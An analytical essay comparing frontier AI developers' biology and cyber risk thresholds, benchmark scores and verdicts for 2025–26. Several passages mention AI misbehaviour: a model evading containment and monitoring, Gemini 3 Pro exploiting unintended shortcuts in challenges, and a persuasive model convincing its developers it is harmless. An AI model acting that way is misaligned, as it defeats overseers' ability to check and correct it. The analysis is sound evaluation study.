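| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Select one answer, early version of the test | No cut-off given |

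The format has a large effect on the score. If a question has five statements and someone guesses whether each is true, they will get all five right 3% of the time. Guessing on a multiple-choice question with five options would score 20%. If a test-taker's judgements of the five statements are independent, the experts' 22.1% corresponds to being right about 74% of statements, and a score of 42% corresponds to 84%. A model that scores nearly twice as high as the experts may therefore be only ten percentage points better at judging individual statements.

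OpenAI's July and August virology results are therefore not on the same scale. Google DeepMind's single-answer scores are not comparable with Anthropic's either.

The choice of questions also affects scores. OpenAI used a set of 350, SecureBio counts 322 in the VCT, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later model, describes a version with 279. In that version, 172 questions require images, and the Beam developers warn against treating their text-only results as scores on the full test.

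SecureBio gave o3 and gpt-5-thinking the same tests for OpenAI's GPT-5 card. On the full VCT, o3 scored 42.0% and gpt-5-thinking 41.4%, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.7 points across ten runs. On the questions without images, o3 scored 44.8% and gpt-5-thinking 46.0%. Neither difference is large enough to show that one model was better.

OpenAI reached different verdicts on these two models. In April 2025, its Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 had not reached High in any category. OpenAI wrote at the time that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. Four months later, it treated gpt-5-thinking as High.

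Anthropic's verdicts did not follow VCT scores either. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average but stayed under ASL-2. Opus 4 scored slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7 and received ASL-3 protections. Sonnet 4 scored below Sonnet 3.7 but still above the experts, and stayed under ASL-2.

Five models scored above the expert average in the harder format. Two of them, Opus 4 and gpt-5-thinking, received stronger protections as a precaution, while Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and o3 did not. Beating the average therefore did not determine the verdict at either company. Whether Anthropic and OpenAI would have treated the same score differently is less clear, because Anthropic's worked examples may have raised its models' scores.

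Grok 4, from a fourth developer, xAI, scored 45.8% on the questions without images in SecureBio's comparison, between o3 and gpt-5-thinking. xAI uses none of the three labels, and when Ho and Berg wrote in June, before Grok 4 came out, they had found no published information from xAI about biological risk tests. Looking only for ASL-3, High or a CCL alert would therefore have missed a model that did as well on this test as one OpenAI treated as High.

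### Testing Claude and GPT under one protocol

In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared them with other companies' models. The later version scored 52.0% on the VCT, the highest result SecureBio had recorded, and outperformed every human expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously done so.

This result helps settle whether the VCT was still useful in 2025. Anthropic had called it "saturated" because even Sonnet 3.7 exceeded the human baseline. Ho and Berg considered it the only common biology benchmark that was not yet largely saturated, since models were still far from a perfect score. Both were right, because the test could no longer help Anthropic rule out a danger but still left room for a stronger model to score higher.

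SecureBio's comparison includes Claude Opus 4, so it might seem to provide the missing connection between a model under ASL-3 and one treated as High. The later GPT-5.5 version scored 56.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and 64.7% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Opus 4 scored higher on both, counting only the questions it answered. In 2025, gpt-5-thinking had scored 48.0% and 53.7% on tests with the same names. Taken at face value, these results would mean that Opus 4 was well ahead of gpt-5-thinking and the two verdicts of 2025 marked quite different levels of knowledge.

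But Opus 4 refused more than half of the molecular biology test and more than 90% of the human pathogen test. The questions it answered may have been easier than the rest. Suppose Opus 4 answered 10 questions out of 100 and got 7 right, while GPT-5.5 answered all 100 and got 65 right, including 8 of the same 10. Opus 4 would score higher, 70% to 65%, even though it did worse on the 10 questions both models answered.

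A fair comparison would use the same questions for both models, with their safeguards off. OpenAI had disabled its biological content filter for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5. If Opus 4 refused questions because of its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic's precaution made it harder for outsiders to measure the model's capability. The 2026 results therefore neither support nor refute the claim that Opus 4 and gpt-5-thinking were equally capable.

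### Models with and without a warning

Each model that prompted a precautionary verdict can be compared with a closely related model that did not. Doing so avoids some of these problems, because the same developer usually tests both models in a similar way.

Opus 4 made its clearest gains over Sonnet 3.7 on the long-form virology tasks, and most of the improvement came from designing molecular sequences rather than writing laboratory protocols. It gained little on the VCT and nothing on the weapons knowledge questions. Together with the planning trial, these results suggest a real increase in capability on some tasks, but they do not show that the increase caused the verdict, since Anthropic had planned the protections in advance.

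ChatGPT agent was from the same family as o3 but had more ways to search and use software. SecureBio gave it 25 VCT questions, including 15 that o3 usually got wrong, to see whether it could answer ones that o3 could not. The agent got the other 10 right but failed the hard ones, much as o3 had.

The agent did better on ten very difficult biology questions that depended on searching the literature, answering 4 correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong and that search should help with, so the sample probably favoured the agent. The agent scored below o3 on two other tests, but its behaviour had apparently changed during testing, and it had begun answering after a single short step. As in SecureBio's expert sessions, the agent's advantage seemed to come from searching, not from greater knowledge of virology.

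The results for gpt-5-thinking show even less sign of a jump. On OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, o3 remained the best model, and on TroubleshootingBench, gpt-5-thinking beat o3 by one percentage point. On a long virology design task, SecureBio gave the helpful-only versions of gpt-5-thinking and o3 scores of 0.825 and 0.830. On a task that involved programming a laboratory robot, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.15 and o3 scored 0.22.

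OpenAI had not found either model to be above the High threshold, so it did not contradict itself by treating them differently. Between April and August, it changed how it acted on its uncertainty. If it had taken its August approach in April, it could have treated o3 as High on much the same scores.

Google DeepMind's pair is harder to judge. Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice benchmark the company reported. But Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had reported the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not trigger a CBRN alert. The specialists who graded the open-ended questions also found that neither model consistently or completely helped with every key step.

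The main difference was the expert panel, which Google DeepMind added for Deep Think. The company had judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro offered "incremental uplift" over searching open sources, while the panel estimated that Deep Think offered substantial uplift in some parts of an attack. Deep Think may well have been more useful to an attacker, and its results in mathematics and coding were much better. But Google DeepMind had also examined it more closely, so the alert could reflect a stronger model, a more thorough test, or both. The panel would have had to assess Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same scenarios to separate these explanations.

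### Do the tests measure the risk of a biological attack?

Ho and Berg conclude that the companies' tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They consider low scores a good sign but high scores very ambiguous, partly because benchmarks leave out much of the real work.

They find the VCT much more informative than the other two common benchmarks because it covers practical knowledge that virologists rarely write down. ProtocolQA relies on artificial errors in published procedures, and a real attacker could look up the correct versions. Many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark could come from a science quiz.

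Sceptics also object that a written test cannot measure manual skill and that a would-be attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg accept that the tests do not fully address either point, but they doubt that these obstacles are always decisive, because some practical knowledge can be put into words and many people already have access to a laboratory.

Ho and Berg also point out in their review that companies are hard to compare because, outside the public benchmarks, people rarely know how one company's model would do on another's test. They consider OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody has published o4-mini's results on Anthropic's planning trial. They counted ten biological risk tests for Opus 4 and four for o3 and o4-mini.

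The number of tests can affect a verdict. Suppose each test independently has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. A company that runs four tests has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, and one that runs ten has a 65% chance. If both companies apply a rule-out test strictly, the one that runs more tests is more likely to find something it cannot dismiss. Ho and Berg worry about the opposite error. They point out that developers may have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger creates extra work, and they suggest that outside testers may deserve more trust.

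Despite these criticisms, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its ASL-3 protections. The tests had not shown that Opus 4 could enable an amateur, but they had made this plausible enough that Anthropic could not rule it out. The same argument would have applied to o3, which OpenAI had released a month earlier without a High verdict. It too had outscored the expert virologists.

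## Cyber thresholds and verdicts

All three companies had defined a biology threshold for helping people who lack expertise, but their cybersecurity policies shared no such subject. In 2025 OpenAI had a threshold for removing obstacles to scaling up attacks, Google DeepMind had one for automating attacks and another for making them cheaper, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Only Google DeepMind reported a cyber warning that year, although the published scores do not show that its models were better at hacking than the other companies' models.

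### What counts as a dangerous cyber capability

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI names two ways a model could do this: automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems whose owners have taken sensible steps to protect them), or automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker into a system). OpenAI worries that a larger volume of familiar attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Unlike the High threshold in biology, this definition does not mention novices or the tools of 2021.

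OpenAI also worries that a model that hacks well and can act for a long time without direction might get past the restrictions used to contain and monitor it. A High verdict in cybersecurity therefore requires safeguards against a misaligned model before OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. OpenAI does not list this requirement for High in biology.

The Critical threshold is much higher. A model meets it if, with tools but no human help, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A model also meets it if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

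Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had two cyber CCLs, which the company quotes in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. A model reaches *Cyber Autonomy Level 1* if it drastically reduces the cost of end-to-end attacks on organisations with limited security. It reaches *Cyber Uplift Level 1* if it cuts at least tenfold the overall cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks, such as ones on well-defended organisations or critical national infrastructure.

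| Threshold | Target | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Reasonably hardened, for whole operations | Remove bottlenecks to scaling, "including by" automation |
| Google DeepMind, Autonomy Level 1 | "limited security posture" | "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks |
| Google DeepMind, Uplift Level 1, February | Strong security or critical infrastructure, among other examples | Cut costs at least tenfold |
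| Google DeepMind, Uplift Level 1, September | Not specified | Add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | None | No threshold |

A tenfold saving on a whole attack is hard to achieve because an attack has many parts. To model the risk from Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years. It divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and asked one or two specialists per attack to estimate what each phase cost. It also estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

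Suppose the seven phases each cost the same and a model makes five of them free. The other two still cost two-sevenths of the original total, so the attack becomes only 3.5 times cheaper. If a phase accounts for more than 10% of the original cost and the model cannot help with it, the model cannot make the whole attack ten times cheaper, however much it saves on the other phases.

In September Google dropped the figure. A model now reaches Uplift Level 1 if its help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm at severe scale. Google DeepMind still uses its tests to estimate how much money a model would save an attacker, but the saving no longer determines whether the model reaches the level. A twofold saving on a popular attack may add much more harm than a tenfold saving on one that few people want to carry out. The November report on Gemini 3 Pro gives a verdict on Uplift Level 1 but not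 on Autonomy Level 1.

### Anthropic's informal use of ASL-3

Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, but set no cyber threshold that would trigger the ASL-3 Standard. The Claude 4 system card confirms that Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold at any AI Safety Level and says the subject needs "ongoing assessment" instead. No cyber test score would therefore have obliged Anthropic to strengthen its protections for Claude Opus 4.

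The same card also uses "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" as informal names for levels of cyber capability. A model at the informal ASL-3 could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or let elite ones run many more operations. At the informal ASL-4, it could help sophisticated state attackers, or let a state with few resources operate like the best-equipped hacking groups. Opus 4 was under ASL-3 protections because of CBRN weapons when Anthropic published these descriptions, so a reader could easily conclude that it had reached the informal cyber ASL-3 too.

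Anthropic repeated the informal usage in August. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 says the model remains below the ASL-4 thresholds in every domain evaluated, including cyber. The addendum later says that no formal cyber threshold exists, and gives this as the reason Anthropic ran only some of its cyber tests. The lack of a threshold therefore affected how much evidence Anthropic collected as well as the label it used.

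Anthropic's informal ASL-3 includes a large increase in small attacks, a kind of harm that is less prominent in the other companies' wording. Anthropic estimates that an attack on a large company typically costs it between a few million and tens of millions of dollars to remedy, and that all such attacks together cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. At $10 million each, 20,000 additional attacks would do $200 billion of damage, which is on the scale that OpenAI calls severe, even if none of them were "high impact" in Google DeepMind's sense.

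### The 2025 verdicts side by side

| Model | Threshold | Developer's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Uplift Level 1 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | None | No "catastrophically risky capabilities" |
| ChatGPT agent | High | Below |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Autonomy Level 1 and Uplift Level 1 | Alert threshold for uplift still met, neither CCL reached |
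| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | "incremental improvements" |
| GPT-5 models | High | Below |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Uplift Level 1 | Alert threshold met, CCL not reached |

The cyber verdicts follow a different pattern from the biology verdicts. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking as High in biology, but they were below High in cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered a cyber alert but no CBRN alert. Google DeepMind responded to the cyber alert by adding mitigations and testing more often, and continued to do so with Deep Think.

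Google DeepMind's alert does not show that Gemini was closer to causing severe harm than GPT-5 was. OpenAI has no published level below High, so a model that is close to High gets the same verdict as one that can barely hack. If OpenAI had set an alert threshold, GPT-5 might or might not have reached it.

The companies also expressed less doubt about cyber than about biology. Google DeepMind wrote that Deep Think had not reached either cyber CCL, but could not rule out that it had reached the CBRN one. OpenAI placed its models below High without saying that it lacked definitive evidence. Hacking is easier to test because a developer can build a harmless copy of a computer network and see whether the model breaks in, but nobody can test a biological attack in the same way.

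### Challenges and scores

All three companies relied mainly on *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated system or solve a similar security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The model has tools and can make several attempts, and the developers usually count a challenge as solved if the model finds the flag in any of them.

Google DeepMind gave Deep Think two sets of tests. The *autonomous cyber offense suite* tests whether the model can attack by itself, which is relevant to Autonomy Level 1. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this suite cannot rule out Uplift Level 1, because a model might help a person with parts of an attack that the suite does not cover. To test for uplift, the company uses the *key skills benchmark*, which has 48 challenges from an outside supplier in reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and avoiding detection.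 Cybersecurity experts review the scores and a sample of the model's work before the company decides on a verdict.

Anthropic grouped its challenges by type, such as attacks on web applications, cryptography and networks. The Claude figures in the table are totals for the five types for which Anthropic published scores. OpenAI commissioned a comparable set of challenges for gpt-5-thinking from Pattern Labs, a company that evaluates AI security risks.

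| Model and test | Easy | Medium | Hard | Attempts at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Think, autonomous offence | 73 of 76 | 13 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 10 to 20 |
| Deep Think, key skills | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 | 32 to 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 of 29 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 14 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 29 | 2 of 15 | 2 of 14 | 30 |
| gpt-5-thinking, Pattern Labs | 17 of 18 | 8 of 14 | 0 of 4 | Several |

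Deep Think did better on the medium challenges in the autonomous suite than any model Google DeepMind had tested before, but it still struggled with the hard challenges in both sets. The company considers the hard challenges the most realistic and cited them as the reason for its verdict. Outside testers found Deep Think's cyber abilities similar to those of earlier models.

Opus 4 was the first Claude model to solve one of Anthropic's network challenges without special assistance. Anthropic regards these challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk because they resemble real operations, with several machines to explore and break into. It also tested Opus 4 on three larger networks of 25 to 50 machines, using software experts designed to help a model direct an attack. Opus 4 generally did better on these networks than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic gives no scores and did not run the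 test on Sonnet 4.

Anthropic publishes cut-offs for its main biology tests but not for any of its cyber tests. It says its nine challenges on exploiting insecure software are effective for ruling out danger, because a model without those skills is unlikely to be much use to an expert. Opus 4 solved five of the nine, but without a cut-off, readers cannot tell whether that score was low enough to rule out danger.

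OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges at high school, college and professional levels. It allowed its models 12 attempts at each and published the scores only in charts. According to OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent, it did slightly better than o3 and o4-mini on the college challenges and slightly worse on the high school and professional ones. In August, gpt-5-thinking showed no improvement over earlier models.

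OpenAI also runs longer exercises, in which a model has to plan and complete an attack on a simulated network. In July, no model completed either of the two exercises, even with a rough plan from the testers. OpenAI expanded the set to five in August. Gpt-5-thinking completed none of them unaided and occasionally completed two with hints. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini completed one exercise unaided in 2 of 30 tries, and completed four of the five at least once with hints.

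A smaller model is unlikely to know more about hacking than a larger one from the same family. OpenAI attributes gpt-5-thinking's low score to its usually stopping work sooner than the smaller model. The score may therefore partly reflect a lack of persistence, which an attacker could perhaps correct by prompting the model to continue. OpenAI judged that even the smaller model did not pose a significant cyber risk, because the exercise it had completed unaided was simple.

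Pattern Labs was more impressed by gpt-5-thinking than OpenAI's own tests might suggest. The model solved several challenges that o3 could not, and did better on those that both could solve. But Pattern Labs found that it would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and that it could not automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or enable the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Those two abilities are almost exactly the conditions in OpenAI's definition of High, so these findings are the most direct outside support for OpenAI's verdict that the model did not reach it.

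### Why the scores do not rank the models

In the "hard" column, Deep Think solved 23% and 33% of the challenges, Opus 4 solved 21% and gpt-5-thinking solved none. These results are difficult to compare, partly because they depend on the number of attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of getting credit rises quickly with the number of attempts.

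| Attempts | Where a developer used this number | Chance of credit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Google DeepMind, hard autonomous challenges | 40% |
| 12 | OpenAI, public challenges | 46% |
| 30 | Anthropic | 79% |
| 50 | Google DeepMind, hard key skills | 92% |

The same model could therefore solve 40% of one set and 92% of another equally difficult set. Small tests also give erratic results when successes are rare. ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at one of OpenAI's network exercises in July, then succeeded once in 30 attempts in August. If its true success rate was 1 in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing all 16 July attempts.

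Giving a model many attempts makes more sense for hacking than for biology, because a hacker usually knows when an attack has worked. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts suit attacks on web applications especially well, since an attacker can rehearse them on a local copy. Failed attempts on a real network are riskier because they may alert its defenders. Anthropic doubts that an occasional success would help a novice, who needs the model to do everything, although it might help an expert.

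The difficulty labels differ as well. Google DeepMind's hard challenges are at the level of an experienced professional, while Anthropic's are expected to take an individual far longer than four hours. A puzzle that takes a professional one hour would count as easy on Anthropic's scale and could count as hard on Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's difficulty scoring system comes from Pattern Labs, which also evaluated gpt-5-thinking, but this doesn't make the Claude and gpt-5-thinking scores comparable. The challenges were different, and OpenAI does not specify whether Pattern Labs used the same difficulty bands for its model.

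The score of gpt-5-thinking is also very uncertain because there were only four hard challenges. A model that could solve 23% of such challenges would fail all four about 35% of the time.

Even scores on the same test can change when a developer revises the challenges in it. OpenAI replaced many of its public challenges between April and July, and its models did roughly 30–50% worse on the new set, so it had to test o3 again to compare it with ChatGPT agent. Before testing Deep Think, Google DeepMind made some key skills challenges more realistic, which lowered older models' scores.

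Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, could have provided a common scale. Anthropic uses it partly to make comparison with other companies' models easier, but OpenAI did not report it for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5, and Google DeepMind did not report it for Deep Think. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each solved 22 of the 39 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, although Opus 4 did better on the wider collection of challenges.

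In May, Opus 4 solved 22 of 40 Cybench challenges. In August, Anthropic used a subset of 35, of which Opus 4 solved 16 and Opus 4.1 solved 18. Removing five challenges could have lowered Opus 4's May count to no fewer than 17, so at least one challenge counted as solved in May and unsolved in August. Opus 4.1 led by only two challenges, so its lead may not reflect a real improvement.

### A model that makes an expert ten times cheaper

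A hypothetical model shows how far the policies diverge. It helps a professional hacker with every phase of an attack on a well-defended company, cutting the cost of the operation from $1 million to $100,000. The hacker still has to direct each phase, and the model cannot complete an attack or find and exploit a vulnerability on its own.

| Policy | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Probably below, though the wording leaves room for argument |
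| Google DeepMind, Uplift Level 1, February | CCL reached |
| Google DeepMind, Autonomy Level 1, February | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, Uplift Level 1, September | Depends on the harm expected |
| Anthropic, formal policy | No threshold to reach |
| Anthropic, informal "ASL-3" | Fits the description |

This model fits the February definition of uplift exactly, because the definition requires a tenfold saving but not automation. The Autonomy CCL could also apply, because Google DeepMind mentions full automation only as an example of how a model could reduce costs. If the expert saved as much when attacking poorly defended organisations, the model would meet the wording of the Autonomy CCL, though hardly its purpose.

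OpenAI's verdict depends on how one reads "including by". It names two routes to High, both involving automation, but the phrase implies that there may be others. One could argue that the model removes the main bottleneck, experts' time, because a group that could run one operation can now run ten. But every operation still needs an expert, so one could also argue that the model only eases the bottleneck.

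OpenAI's tests would probably lead to the lower verdict. They measure what a model can do alone or with a few hints, so a model that is useful only when a professional uses it could fail nearly all of them. Google DeepMind's key skills benchmark has a similar problem because it also tests the model working alone. Google DeepMind uses the automation of those skills as a proxy for the money a human attacker would save.

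Under the September wording, the verdict would depend on how attackers responded to the lower price. Suppose there are four attacks a year, each doing $500 million of damage. If the lower price raises the number to 40, the extra damage is $18 billion a year. If a shortage of willing experts or the fear of arrest limits the number to five, the extra damage is $500 million. Google does not say which of these amounts would be severe. Even $18 billion is well short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

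Anthropic would have no formal verdict. The model would let elite attackers run many more operations, which is part of the informal description of ASL-3, but Anthropic's policy would not require the ASL-3 Standard for that capability.

A model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's Uplift Level 1, so OpenAI's threshold is not simply the stricter of the two. A model that fully automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, but did nothing else, would meet the second of OpenAI's conditions. If that work made up two of an attack's seven equally expensive phases, automating it would cut the total cost by only 29%, far short of the tenfold reduction that Google DeepMind required in February.

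### Gemini 3 Pro and the limits of an alert

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind assessed in November 2025, solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the key skills benchmark. Google DeepMind gives 6 of 12 as the previous score for its Gemini 2.5 models. It had reported 4 of 12 for Deep Think in August, but it now allowed up to 200 attempts per challenge, which may explain some of the difference.

The model found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 challenges it was credited with solving. Google DeepMind's experts concluded that it could probably have solved them properly, so the company counted both as a precaution. Without those two, the score would have been 9 of 12, still well above the earlier models' scores.

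Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of the hard challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved half or fewer, yet Google DeepMind judged that both had met the alert threshold but not reached the CCL. The verdict stayed the same because the company had prepared a harder test. Its 13 new challenges simulate complete multi-stage attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro could not finish any of them. The company said these preliminary results confirmed that the model was below the CCL.

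Failing all 13 challenges is good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks alone. Suppose an attack has four stages and a model passes each of them 60% of the time. It would complete the attack in about 13% of attempts and have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model that fails every challenge has probably met stages it can almost never pass.

The result is weaker evidence about uplift, for the same reason that the autonomous suite could not rule out Uplift Level 1. A model could fail at one stage every time and still save an expert most of the work on the others. Scores for each stage would help show whether this happened, but Google DeepMind reported only that the model had not solved any challenge from start to finish. It had the experts' cost estimates to help interpret the results. Outside testers also found that the model was quicker than people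 at some well-defined tasks but had more trouble with hard ones.

### High and Critical in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a launch as High in cybersecurity for the first time, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Six months earlier, it had placed the GPT-5 models below that level. It applied the High level as a precaution, as it had when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

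Seven months later, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In early August it had said only that it could not rule this out. The two verdicts are not enough to tell whether OpenAI's models improved as much in those seven months as the change from High to Critical suggests, because the High verdict for GPT-5.3-Codex was precautionary. That model may have been somewhat below the High threshold, or already well above it.

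If OpenAI judged Astra by its April 2025 wording, the other companies' definitions would matter less than they do for weaker models. A model that can exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help would almost certainly have met Google DeepMind's February definition of uplift. It would also resemble Anthropic's informal ASL-4, which Anthropic expected models to reach by finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities with expert or superhuman skill.

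*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 update, still includes a cyber domain. Google DeepMind's finding on Gemini 3 Pro predates both of OpenAI's new verdicts, so comparing "alert" with "High" or "Critical" would mean comparing a model from November 2025 with ones released three and ten months later.

In February 2026, OpenAI gave its first High verdict in cybersecurity, to GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic put its rewritten policy into effect. A Claude model that hacked as well as GPT-5.3-Codex would not have crossed that policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or AI research on hacking skill alone. OpenAI had High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity, but Anthropic had set no cyber threshold in 2025.

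## Risk domains that one developer tracked and another left unassessed

A company can announce that a model has crossed a threshold only in a domain where it has set one. In 2025 the three companies' lists of domains overlapped but did not match. All three had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI research. Anthropic had none for cyber attacks, and only Google DeepMind had capability levels for deception. There are four common reasons why a verdict may be missing or hard to check:

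- The company has no threshold, so no test result can count as crossing it.
- It has a threshold but no test for it, and infers the verdict from tests of something else.
- It has test results but does not publish them.
- It leaves the testing to outsiders, such as a government agency.

More than one reason can apply to the same domain. A company may also test an ability it has no threshold for, as Anthropic did with hacking.

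| Domain, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Published tests | Published tests | Published tests |
| Chemical weapons | Outside testing, no published results | No separate test, biology stands in | One multiple-choice test, otherwise outside testing |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Outside testing, unpublished | No threshold | Own tests, no published scores |
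| Cyber attacks | No threshold, but published tests | Published tests | Published tests |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No threshold | No threshold from April | No threshold until September |
| Deceptive alignment | No threshold, but a published assessment | No threshold | Published tests |
| AI research | Published tests | Threshold, with o3 below it | Published tests of automation, none of acceleration |

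A company may have both a threshold and a test without clearly linking them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared developers' safety frameworks and found no clear mapping from Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds to particular tests or scores. It found no public framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, so none of those three could have announced a verdict like ASL-3 or High, however capable its models were.

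### Chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons

CBRN-3 covers four kinds of weapon, but the evidence Anthropic published on Claude Opus 4 concerns only biological weapons. The company ran no chemical tests of its own because it prioritized biology. It relied instead on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, two government bodies that test AI models, and did not report their findings.

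Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, since February 2024 to evaluate its models for nuclear and radiological weapons risks. Anthropic does not publish the results. To protect nuclear secrets, the NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so the company may not know exactly what its model got right.

These gaps matter more for a finding that a model is safe than for a finding that it may be dangerous. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it gives significant help with any one of the four kinds of weapon, so biology alone was enough to justify the protections on Opus 4. Clearing a model requires evidence on all four. Anthropic's detailed finding on Claude Sonnet 4 was that it remained below the thresholds of concern for "bioweapons-related capabilities". If a model had an independent 5% chance of being above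 the threshold in each of the other three areas, clearing it in biology would still leave a 14% chance that it was above the threshold in at least one of them.

The protections had the same gap, because the first ASL-3 classifiers screened only for biological weapons, though Anthropic was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. If Opus 4 had been more dangerous in chemistry than in biology, its main new defence would not have covered the greater danger.

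OpenAI left nuclear and radiological weapons out of its High and Critical thresholds when it rewrote its framework in April 2025. It gave two main reasons. The knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is extensive and secret, so nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply. OpenAI continued to train its models to refuse dangerous questions about these weapons and tested whether they did, but such tests don't measure what a model knows.

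The argument about fissile material is convincing for nuclear weapons but does not apply to a radiological device, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI expected its nuclear research to inform its work on radiological weapons, but it prioritized nuclear risks because it considered them much more severe.

OpenAI used biology as a proxy for the whole category when it judged "biological and chemical" capability, although it promises safeguards against both kinds of threat. The five automated tests it reported for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 were all about biology. A High verdict based on those tests is still valid for the category, because the threshold requires help with biological *or* chemical threats. A verdict below High is less reliable, because a model could be weak in virology but strong in chemistry.

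Google DeepMind published evidence on more of the four areas than the other two developers did. Its open-ended questions for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think covered every area except chemistry, for which it relied on a multiple-choice benchmark and outside testers.

Google DeepMind did not specify which kinds of weapon the CBRN alert for Deep Think concerned. It wrote only that the model had enough technical knowledge in "certain CBRN scenarios and stages". The alert may have concerned biological weapons, like the verdicts on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, or partly another kind, in which case the three best-known verdicts of 2025 did not all concern the same kind of weapon.

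The companies had a reasonable case for concentrating on biology. Anthropic focused on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics, and OpenAI reasoned similarly. Unlike a chemical agent, a pathogen can spread far beyond the people first exposed to it. A private company can also study biology more easily than nuclear weapons, because far less of the relevant knowledge is secret.

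In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) criticised much of OpenAI's new policy but accepted this part. He considers biology by far the biggest of the four threats. That is a good reason to test biology first and most thoroughly, but it is not evidence of how much a given model would help with the other three.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Until April 2025, OpenAI's framework had a persuasion category with its own thresholds. Its Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The version released that month has no persuasion category, even among the areas that OpenAI only studies.

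OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of them needed a society-wide response. It pointed to its ban on using its products for political campaigning, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. It did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed to meet.

Mowshowitz concluded that persuasion must have failed the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. He objected that persuasion could be impossible to reverse because the people it had worked on would not want to reverse it. He also argued that a model at the old Critical level could convince its own developers that it was harmless, and that no response from society could deal with such a model. In his view, a company should start measuring a danger long before it arrives.

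His objection is strongest for models much more persuasive than those of 2025. Ordinary political propaganda seldom does damage on the scale that OpenAI calls severe, and people can expose and answer it. But by dropping the category, OpenAI also dropped its commitment to check at each major release whether its models were still limited to ordinary propaganda.

Five months later, Google added a CCL for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably result in additional harm at a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and does not say which situations count as high-stakes.

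Google, like OpenAI, expects manipulation to do its damage slowly and society to be able to defend itself. OpenAI cited society's role to help explain why it had no threshold, while Google cited it to explain why a model at the threshold needed only modest protection against theft. So the two companies may have agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to track it.

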